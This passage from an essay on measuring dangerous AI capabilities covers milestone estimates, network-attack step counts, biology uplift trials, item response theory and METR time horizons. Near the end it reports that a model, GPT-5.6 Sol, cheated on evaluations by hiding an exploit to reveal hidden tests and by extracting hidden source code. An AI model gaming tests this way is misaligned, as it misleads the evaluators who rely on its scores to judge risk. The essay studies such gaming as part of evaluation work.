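The milestone method did well under strict grading, where only one of the ten measured rates fell outside its interval. Under outcome grading seven of the ten did, and all seven estimates were too low. The method underestimates because it counts a run as a failure unless every intermediate value was submitted correctly and in order, even if the final answer is right. Someone worried about the outcome would count such a run as a success. In the scavenger hunt, 79 of 100 full runs ended with the right answer, but 33 of those 79 had not met that condition. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow with harder tasks. A programmer repairing a large piece of software, for instance, can often fix the faults in several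 orders, and any fixed list of milestones leaves out most of those orders.

A couple of the seven misses may be noise. A rate of 25% measured on 100 runs has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the marathon task's 25% is compatible with an upper limit of 23.2%, and the miss on the Collatz task was less than one point. But chance does not explain the measured rate of 91% on another task, where the upper limit was 64.9%. The more serious limitation is that nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more, whereas testers need milestones mainly when success is very rare. The experiment gives a reason to expect underestimates in such cases but doesn't show how large they would be.

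If the prepared starting points are realistic, a high milestone estimate is good evidence that a model can finish the task by at least one route. But a low estimate may only mean that the testers thought of the wrong route, and this error is unsafe because it makes the model seem less capable than it is.

The expert method did much worse because its formula for bits halves the estimate even when the expert takes the top-ranked action. The doubling task has eight steps, in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. If the expert takes the top-ranked action at every step, the estimate is (½)⁸, or 0.4%, which is the figure in the table. The model completed the task 96% of the time. The multiplier should be close to 1 for a step that almost any sampled action would complete, but the formula never allows more than ½.

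Adjusting the results afterwards would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a tester can add trivial steps, such as printing a greeting at the end, to an easy task until it requires as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks then have the same score but very different success rates, so no conversion from bits to probability can be right for both.

The record of expert choices can be useful even without converting it to a probability. The model in the earlier example breaks into a practice network almost every time once someone names the vulnerable machine. An expert choosing among its sampled actions would go far down the list at the step where it picks a machine, but would take one of the first actions at nearly every other step. A tester could see from this pattern that the model needs help at only one point. This method takes a lot of expert time, since someone has to read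 several possible actions at every step of every run.

### What a failed attempt wipes out

If a model fails every attempt at every milestone, the tester again has only failures to analyse, but they are broken down by milestone, unlike a series of failed full runs. This happened when Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a task called "Implement paper", which they had divided into four milestones. Without expert guidance, each model made ten attempts at every milestone and failed all forty. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the probability that a single complete run would succeed. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed these results to find out how many attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt.

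The answer depends on what happens after a failure. To see why, suppose that the model has the same success rate *p* at every milestone. At the confidence level they use, 97.5%, the highest rate compatible with forty failures is the one at which forty failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 8.8%

This is the same reasoning as the rule of three, with a stricter confidence level.

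If every failure sends the model back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row to finish. The chance of doing so from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. A series of *B* attempts has *B* − 3 places where four successes in a row could begin, so the chance of finishing is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600, which is no more than 1% for up to 169 attempts. This bound slightly overstates the risk, because a run that fails at its second or third milestone uses up more than one of those places. A computer-assisted proof, which also covers unequal success rates, raises the limit to 185 attempts.

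If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere in the series. With an 8.8% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support a limit of 10 attempts if the model keeps its progress and 185 if it does not.

These figures from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that more testing widens the gap. The middle column uses the simpler bound, the one that gives 169 rather than 185.

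| Failures recorded at each of four milestones | Attempts allowed if failure means starting again | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

On a task with four milestones, doubling the testing roughly doubles the number of attempts it can cover if the model keeps its progress after a failure, but multiplies that number by about 15 if the model must start again. This is because doubling the testing halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone, which cuts the chance of passing all four in a single attempt by a factor of 16. The difference matters most for large campaigns. Keeping the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 recorded failures if every failure meant starting again, but about 16 million if progress were kept.

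In real tasks, a failed step usually wipes out some of the earlier progress but not all of it. A hacker who has stolen a password still has it if the next step fails, but one who is caught may lose everything gained so far. Someone growing cells can lose weeks of work to contamination, or only a day's if they froze a sample. Testers who report a bound for a task of many steps should therefore explain how much progress an attacker would lose after a failure, though few could determine this from the test alone.

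All these figures also depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rates testers measure from prepared starting points are at least as high as the rates in real use, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. The test does not check this assumption, which fails if the model learns from its mistakes during an attempt or if the situations it reaches by itself are easier than the prepared ones. The calculation also leaves out any route to the goal that skips a milestone, which was the main source of error in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

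Multiplying success rates for separate milestones can be most misleading when the successes share a cause. Suppose a model interprets a task correctly in one session out of 20 and then passes every milestone, but fails them all in the other 19 sessions. Testers who used a fresh session for each attempt would measure a 5% success rate at each of two milestones and multiply the rates to estimate a 0.25% chance of passing both. The true chance of passing both in one session is 5%, 20 times as high.

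In the script-editing task from the table above, the milestone estimate depended heavily on the starting point for the second milestone. The estimate was 0.1% when the researchers started that milestone from the model's own earlier work, which was mostly poor, and 4.3% when they started it from a human-written solution. Many evaluation reports would mention this choice only in an appendix, but it changed the estimate more than fortyfold. In full runs, the model passed both milestones once in 100 attempts, which is too few successes to tell which estimate was nearer the truth.

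### Steps completed in a simulated network attack

Counting the steps a model completes can be informative even without converting the count into a probability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

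Counting only completed attacks would have given Opus 4.6 and every weaker model a score of zero. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with any success rate from zero to about 26%, so that score would have given little idea of how close the best models were to completing an attack. The step count showed that Opus 4.6 could already get halfway through the 32 steps. That may not be half the difficulty, though, because nobody has shown that the steps are equally hard.

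Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over its 10 attempts, or about 220 in all. The three complete attacks account for 96 of those, which leaves about 124 for the other seven attempts, or just under 18 each. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got on average only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did. One possible explanation is that the attack has a hard stretch somewhere around the middle and gets easier after that. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, since the seven failures might have ended at widely scattered points. The number of steps completed in each attempt would settle the question, and is more useful than the average for judging how near a model is to finishing.

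In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10.

Where a model stops can also change how to interpret its failure. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, is meant to test attacks on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview never completed it in April, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

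In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described a test of GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the step counts can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Starting the model with the first 11 steps already complete, as in the milestone method, would help to separate the two. If it then completed step 12, it would have the skill for that step, and the stall would more likely come from trouble keeping a long plan going. If it failed repeatedly, a missing skill would be the more likely explanation.

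### Steps completed by novices in a laboratory

The same approach works for tests of people using a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial in which AI had no significant effect on whether 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience finished a multi-stage procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

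Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the internet group's actual rate, they calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the models gave no useful help.

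Hong and colleagues combined the results of the trial's five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have lowered the chance of success or raised it considerably, and they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the results call for some caution. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful result, because it makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models in this way.

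They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of these steps, the exception being the last step of the DNA assembly task. These 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches the tenth step of a task has also passed the first nine. An early lead can therefore last to the end even if AI gives no further help. Under a statistical model that accounts for this ordering, the probability that the AI group tended to get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

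The models were more helpful for cell culture than for DNA assembly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for that task from the models. For DNA assembly, they had to choose the right fragments and reagents from a long list, and the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group first requested materials sooner, but was no quicker to request the correct ones.

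Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further through a procedure may be more likely to finish it eventually, which would make the AI group's progress a warning even without more completions. That depends on what is keeping them from finishing. More time might be enough for someone held up by slow work or repeated small errors. But someone who needs the right DNA sequence, and whose only adviser is a model that keeps supplying the wrong one, could make no progress in another eight weeks, until a later model gets the sequence right.

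## Why differences between results carry information

Milestones help because they let testers distinguish between attempts that would otherwise all count as failures. A set of whole tasks can do the same if the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model passes every task that takes an expert ten minutes, half of those that take an hour and none that take a day. Testers can then estimate its ability fairly well, whereas they would have seen only failures if every task had taken a day.

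### Four ways in which results vary

Results vary because tasks differ in difficulty, systems differ in ability, the same system can behave differently from one run to the next, and testers change the conditions.

Differences in a system's results across tasks show the limits of its ability. Comparing results between systems shows whether scores vary with ability at all. It also shows which tasks are hard, since a task only the strongest systems pass is probably difficult.

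Differences between repeated runs are mostly noise when the aim is to measure ability. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may find the flaw in a program on one run and miss it on the next. The amount of noise still shows how reliable the system is, and it is often smaller than one might expect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, which the systems had usually attempted several times each. If every run were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and how long the task takes people, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. This correlation between attempts also makes a long run of failures weaker evidence when it comes from only a few tasks.

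Changing the test conditions can reveal what limits a system's performance. If a model's score rises when testers let it use more tokens, some of its earlier failures came from the token limit rather than a lack of skill. In an AISI study reported by The Decoder, larger token budgets helped newer models more than older ones, and helped most where a model could check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model's score levelled off within the standard budget.

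When test conditions differ by accident, a model with better tools can look like a more able model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) avoids this confusion by treating each combination of model and condition as a separate test-taker. The paper also reports evidence that planning involves two distinct abilities, so one number may not be enough to describe a system.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

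Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the ability of the test-takers from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest version, a system with ability *θ* attempts a task of difficulty *b*, and its chance of success is a logistic function of the difference:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together from a record of which systems passed which tasks.

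A task is informative about a system's ability if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of success, compared with how much the result varies by luck. The change in *p* for a small change in ability is the slope of the logistic curve, which is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians define information as the slope squared divided by the variance, so for one task

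information = [*p*(1 − *p*)]² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*)

Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For 100 equally difficult tasks, this gives:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per task | Standard error from 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
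| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 |

If the system passes 99% of the tasks, a 95% interval for its ability extends about two units either way. That range includes both systems that would pass some harder task 12% of the time and systems that would pass it 88% of the time. It would take about 2,500 of these easy tasks to match the precision of 100 tasks that the system passes half the time. The figures are the same for tasks so hard that the system passes 1% of them.

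A run of failures can be nearly conclusive, as shown earlier, but only about whether a system has reached the threshold. Suppose a system at the threshold would pass half the tasks, and the system under test fails all 100. The failures practically rule out that it is at the threshold, but they show very little about how far below it is. Testers who want to know the distance, perhaps to see whether the next model is closer, also need easier tasks.

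They also need enough systems to establish how hard the tasks are. An examination board can test its questions on many people, but, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an AI evaluation may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, which makes the difficulty estimates much less precise. The paper proposes using the probability a model assigns to each answer in a multiple-choice test, as well as whether its answer is right. Two models might both choose every correct answer, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 99%, and the probabilities would distinguish them even though their marks were the same. This method is less useful for a long hacking task, which has no short list of possible answers.

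### Why uniform results give no estimate

Testers usually estimate a system's ability by finding the value that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose a system fails 20 tasks, all of difficulty 0. If its ability is −2, the probability of 20 failures is 8%. At −4 it is 70%, and at −6 it is 95%. The probability keeps rising as the ability falls, so no finite value fits best. If the system passes all 20 tasks, there is also no best estimate, because the probability keeps rising as the ability rises. In both cases, testers can still calculate a bound on the ability, as they do with the rule of three.

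A tester can get an estimate of ability from the 20 failures by adding a prior, an assumption about how plausible each ability was before the test. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after the failures is −2.1, which means an 11% chance of passing such a task. With a standard deviation of 3, it is −3.8, or a 2% chance. The results are the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference in the chance of passing comes entirely from the tester's choice of prior.

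### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a relative of this model to produce one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and set the length of each task at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Each AI system then made about eight attempts at each task. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

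*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the system's time horizon. The slope, *β*, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a system with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 passes half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a dozen variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

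This model measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, instead of estimating difficulty from the systems' own results. Kwa and colleagues can therefore fit each system separately, and a system's horizon does not change when another system takes the test. However, in a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that a horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

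The fit needs both successes and failures. If a system passes every task, a longer horizon always fits better than a shorter one, so the estimate is infinite. If it fails every task, the estimate is zero. The slope can't be estimated in either case, because the success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer. For example, a gentle decline and a sudden collapse just beyond the longest task would fit a perfect record equally well. If a system passes every task under one hour and fails every task over two hours, its horizon must be somewhere in between, but a steeper curve always fits better, so there is no best slope. The fit works well only if there is a range of lengths over which the system passes some tasks and fails others.

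Testers can cause failures on purpose. In one set of hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. AISI acknowledges that the limited results understate what the models can do, but it can use them to compare the models with each other and with earlier models.

When a system has few failures, its estimated time horizon may depend on tasks that seem to have little to do with it. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. The short failures had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, it was steeper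 and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Opus 4.6 was close to the end of METR's task suite, so there were few results on long tasks to constrain the curve. METR also compared several ways of fitting the data, and giving every system the same slope best predicted results left out of the fit, which suggests that the results are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each system.

### When weak and strong systems score the same

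Suppose a new model and one from two years earlier get the same score on the same 50 tasks, even though the new model is clearly better on other tests of the same skill. The tasks may be too hard if both models fail nearly all of them, or too easy if both pass nearly all of them. Adding easier tasks in the first case, or harder ones in the second, should separate the models.

If neither change works, the test may be broken. A tester can check by submitting the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty file, which should fail. A grader that accepts or rejects both would give every model the same score.

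The test may also run correctly but measure something other than the intended skill. Both models might be losing marks because of an awkward formatting rule or because they refuse some of the requests. The tester can change only the suspected cause, for example by simplifying the formatting rule, and see whether the gap between their scores widens. Reading a sample of the failed attempts is often a quicker way to check.

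Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 six real software tasks from METR's own code. On four of them, all three models scored zero or nearly zero. One of these four only required adding simple comments to ten files. It took the code's maintainers less than five minutes and an outside contractor more than an hour and a half, but none of the models completed it in about 30 runs. The models appeared to struggle with the amount of context that real code involves, so their failures are weak evidence about whether they can write comments. On another of the six tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged full marks and o1 averaged 0.85 out of 1, while GPT-4o scored zero, so the test was not simply broken.

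### Learning from which tasks a system passes

Two systems can also get the same score by passing different tasks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) estimates several abilities at once from the pattern of passes and failures. It first does this for 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. For each of 69 tasks, it records the reward's size, distance and direction.

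In their model, an agent succeeds only if it both sees the reward and reaches it, so the chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. The model also allows for random errors and a tendency to turn left or right. An agent probably has poor vision if it misses small rewards nearby, and trouble navigating if it misses large rewards far away. Bayesian inference uses the whole pattern of results to estimate each ability, with a margin of error. Unlike item response theory, the method needs results from only one system, because it derives difficulty from the recorded features of the tasks.

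Burden and colleagues then held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results on them. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the predictions were better than using the agent's average score. Results at the extremes gave little information. They estimated both abilities at close to zero for an agent that passed 4% of the time. For one that passed 99% of the time, they estimated both at the top of the scale, the highest level that tasks of that size and distance could measure.

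In a second experiment, one team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and another team had to infer these from the results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did particularly well with those that had a single weakness. But it failed to detect the "fraudsters", which did not understand that a hidden object still exists and instead relied on tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible. The estimates were least accurate for agents whose behaviour depended on something the statistical model left out. For example, one agent reliably understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups, and its failures on other tasks counted in the model as evidence that it lacked the ability.

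A similar analysis could help with the practice network that a model almost never breaks into unless someone names the vulnerable machine. If testers varied the number of machines separately from the difficulty of the flaw, they might find that the model fails only when there are many machines to search. They would need someone who knows which features make an attack difficult, and enough attempts to cover the variations. Burden and colleagues consider the need for detailed subject knowledge to be the biggest obstacle to using their method.

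### Making the most of a few expensive runs

Testers of AI agents often cannot afford that many attempts, since solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical tools that AISI developed partly for this situation. The tools use hierarchical models, which reflect the fact that runs belong to tasks, tasks belong to subject areas, and several systems may attempt the same tasks.

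Suppose an AI model passes all three web-hacking tasks but only 60% of hacking tasks overall. A tester could estimate its success rate on web hacking as 100%, using only those three results, or as 60%, using all the hacking results. A hierarchical statistical model gives an estimate in between, closer to 60% if the AI model's results are usually similar across areas and closer to 100% if they vary widely. The estimate depends more on the web-hacking results as more of them come in.

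AISI's *HiBayES* summary describes a trial of its tools on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. Although models always or never solved some of the tasks, the tools could still estimate that more reasoning effort improved some of the models. A version that allowed runs of the same task to succeed or fail together also fitted better than one that treated them as independent. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics competition and on a benchmark of tool use. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, reports that methods that ignore the grouping of runs by task give biased estimates and can suggest nonexistent differences between models.

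Hierarchical models are sensible when some tasks have uniform results and others do not, because the results on the varied tasks help estimate the uniform ones. They help much less when a system fails every task in every area. The estimate for that system then depends on the prior and on the model's assumptions about how similar systems are to each other.

### Where on the scale danger begins

A sceptic could accept all of this and object that the results only show how systems compare with one another, not where danger begins, as with the biological tests for Claude Mythos 5.2. The item response formula supports the objection because it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every predicted success rate unchanged, so the scale's zero is arbitrary and nothing in the results marks a dangerous level.

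Time horizons have a similar weakness, even though they are measured in hours. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI systems relative to how long they take people, every system's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the trend across systems than in any single system's horizon.

The dangerous point has to come from outside the test, and expert baselines are one source. If a threshold refers to work that takes a professional a week, timing professionals shows which tasks are relevant. But the times depend on which professionals are chosen. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Good baselines are also scarce for long tasks, where they matter most. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. *BRIDGE* (2026)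 tries to predict human completion times from models' results, so that each new benchmark would not need its own human timings.

Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were all roughly equally hard. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who ties ability to an outside measure check whether that measure predicts success and whether equal steps on it represent equal differences in ability across its range. They also ask whether the tasks represent the real work, which matters even more for a danger threshold.

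Expert time measures labour, but thresholds usually concern harm. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closer to measuring harm. Suppose a developer runs trials with two models, one scoring 1 on a scale of biological ability and the other scoring 3. The weaker model makes no detectable difference to novices, while the stronger one triples the number who complete a harmless version of a dangerous procedure. If the developer defines "significant" help as tripling that number, the threshold is probably between 1 and 3, and the developer should treat a new model that scores 3.5 as past it until evidence shows otherwise.

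This assumes that the score predicts how much a model helps in practice. That assumption can fail, and seems to have failed when models improved novices' written protocols without a clear effect on their laboratory work. AISI suggests that its hierarchical tools might one day predict the results of uplift studies from automated benchmarks. Checking such predictions would require trials with several models of different ability, including some whose benchmark scores might not match their effect on laboratory work.

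## What follows when every attempt succeeds

A model that passes every task is at least as capable as the tasks require, but testers can't tell how much more capable it is. Knowing where danger begins on a scale of ability is then of little use, because they can't place the model on that scale. Whether the model is past the danger threshold depends on how the tasks compare with the dangerous activity itself.

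An argument much like the one about uniform failure concludes that full marks carry no information about danger:

1. A system just able enough to do the proxy tasks would pass all of them.
2. A system past the danger threshold would pass all of them too.
3. So full marks cannot tell one from the other.

A perfect score can raise the probability that a system is past a dangerous threshold, because it rules out systems too weak to pass. Suppose that before a test of 50 tasks, a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is too weak to pass them all, a 30% chance that it can pass them but is below the threshold, and a 10% chance that it is past the threshold. A perfect score rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two at three to one, so the probability that the system is past the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Another 50 successes on similar tasks would leave it at 25%,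 because both remaining kinds of system would be certain to pass them.

The argument also assumes that the tasks are easier than the threat. If they were at least as hard, any system that could do them would already be past the threshold. Developers often choose easier tasks on purpose, because failing an easy task can rule a danger out. A model that cannot find the fault in an experiment on a harmless virus probably can't guide a novice through work on a dangerous one. Once models pass such a test, it can no longer rule out the danger, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because the test is too easy. In 2025, Anthropic described one of its biology tests as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the danger it was meant to detect.

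A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

### How far beyond the tasks

A perfect score gives testers a lower bound on a system's success rate, but only for tasks like those in the test. If a system passes 50 separate one-hour tasks, the calculation behind the rule of three shows with 95% confidence that its success rate on such tasks is at least 94%. To turn this into a time horizon, the tester has to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system that passes 94% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about 25 hours with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, but about four hours with a steeper slope of 2. The 50 successes fit either slope, so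 the tester has to choose one on other grounds, and the choice changes the bound sixfold.

METR had a milder form of this problem in 2026, when models began to pass many of its longest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and that the 95% interval around the model's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

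Claude Mythos Preview went further. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and published the result in May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the point beyond which METR no longer gives precise estimates, not the statistical lower bound, which is 8.5 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long.

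According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually runs each task six times, which would give 30 runs on those five tasks. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only five independent results, and a system able to do half of all such tasks would pass at least four of the five 19% of the time. A system able to do 80% of them would pass at least four 74% of the time. Even a strong result on the five longest tasks would therefore be consistent with a wide range of abilities. METR said, however, that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones.

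Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite is exhausted only because METR asks for 50% success, and that a standard of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of headroom. He is right that a higher standard moves the measurement back to lengths where METR has more tasks. With a slope of 0.86, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly three hours. The standard can't be raised much further, though. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort it.

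The success rate that matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can try again needs less reliability than a company that wants to hand its research over to AI. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Retrying helps less than that in practice, because repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. On tasks close to the time horizon of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The result varied between runs only on the remaining third.

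### When a few successes may not be genuine

Near the top of a test, the estimate can depend on how testers score a handful of runs. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

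| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

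Each way of scoring the cheating attempts assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it could not have solved those tasks honestly, counting them as successes assumes it could have, and discarding them assumes it would have done about as well on them as on other tasks of the same length. The scores don't show which assumption is right. METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, though it warns that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats.

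METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This seems reasonable for a model that continues the trend. The argument would be weakest for a model that broke the trend, which is also when evaluators would most need a test hard enough to measure its capabilities.

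### Learning from how a model succeeds

When models pass every task in a test, the usual remedy is a harder test, but difficult tasks take a long time to write and check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a study by LASR Labs, AISI and others, looks for more information in tests that models already pass. For example, two models may get the same score for repairing a program, while their transcripts, the full records of their work, show that one did it directly and the other after an hour of false starts.

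To test whether transcripts predict ability, the researchers recreated saturation from past results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as a reference for predicting the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated tasks. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each new model's actual ability on the harder tasks and compared it with the prediction. The main experiment covered 16 target models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

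The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and decides which shows more ability. The method then predicts a new model's ability from these comparisons and the known abilities of the reference models. The baseline used scores alone. Since every score was perfect, it could only assign each new model the average ability of the reference models. The table gives the mean squared error of both methods, in squared units of the ability scale.

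| Domain | Scores alone | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall the squared error fell by a factor of 5.3, but the typical error fell by a factor of only 2.3, from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The baseline is also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than the previous generation's average. A tester who simply assumed the usual improvement would probably have beaten it too. Even so, the results for coding and cybersecurity are encouraging, because these were the two domains where the advantage over the baseline was statistically significant, and both matter for dangerous capabilities.

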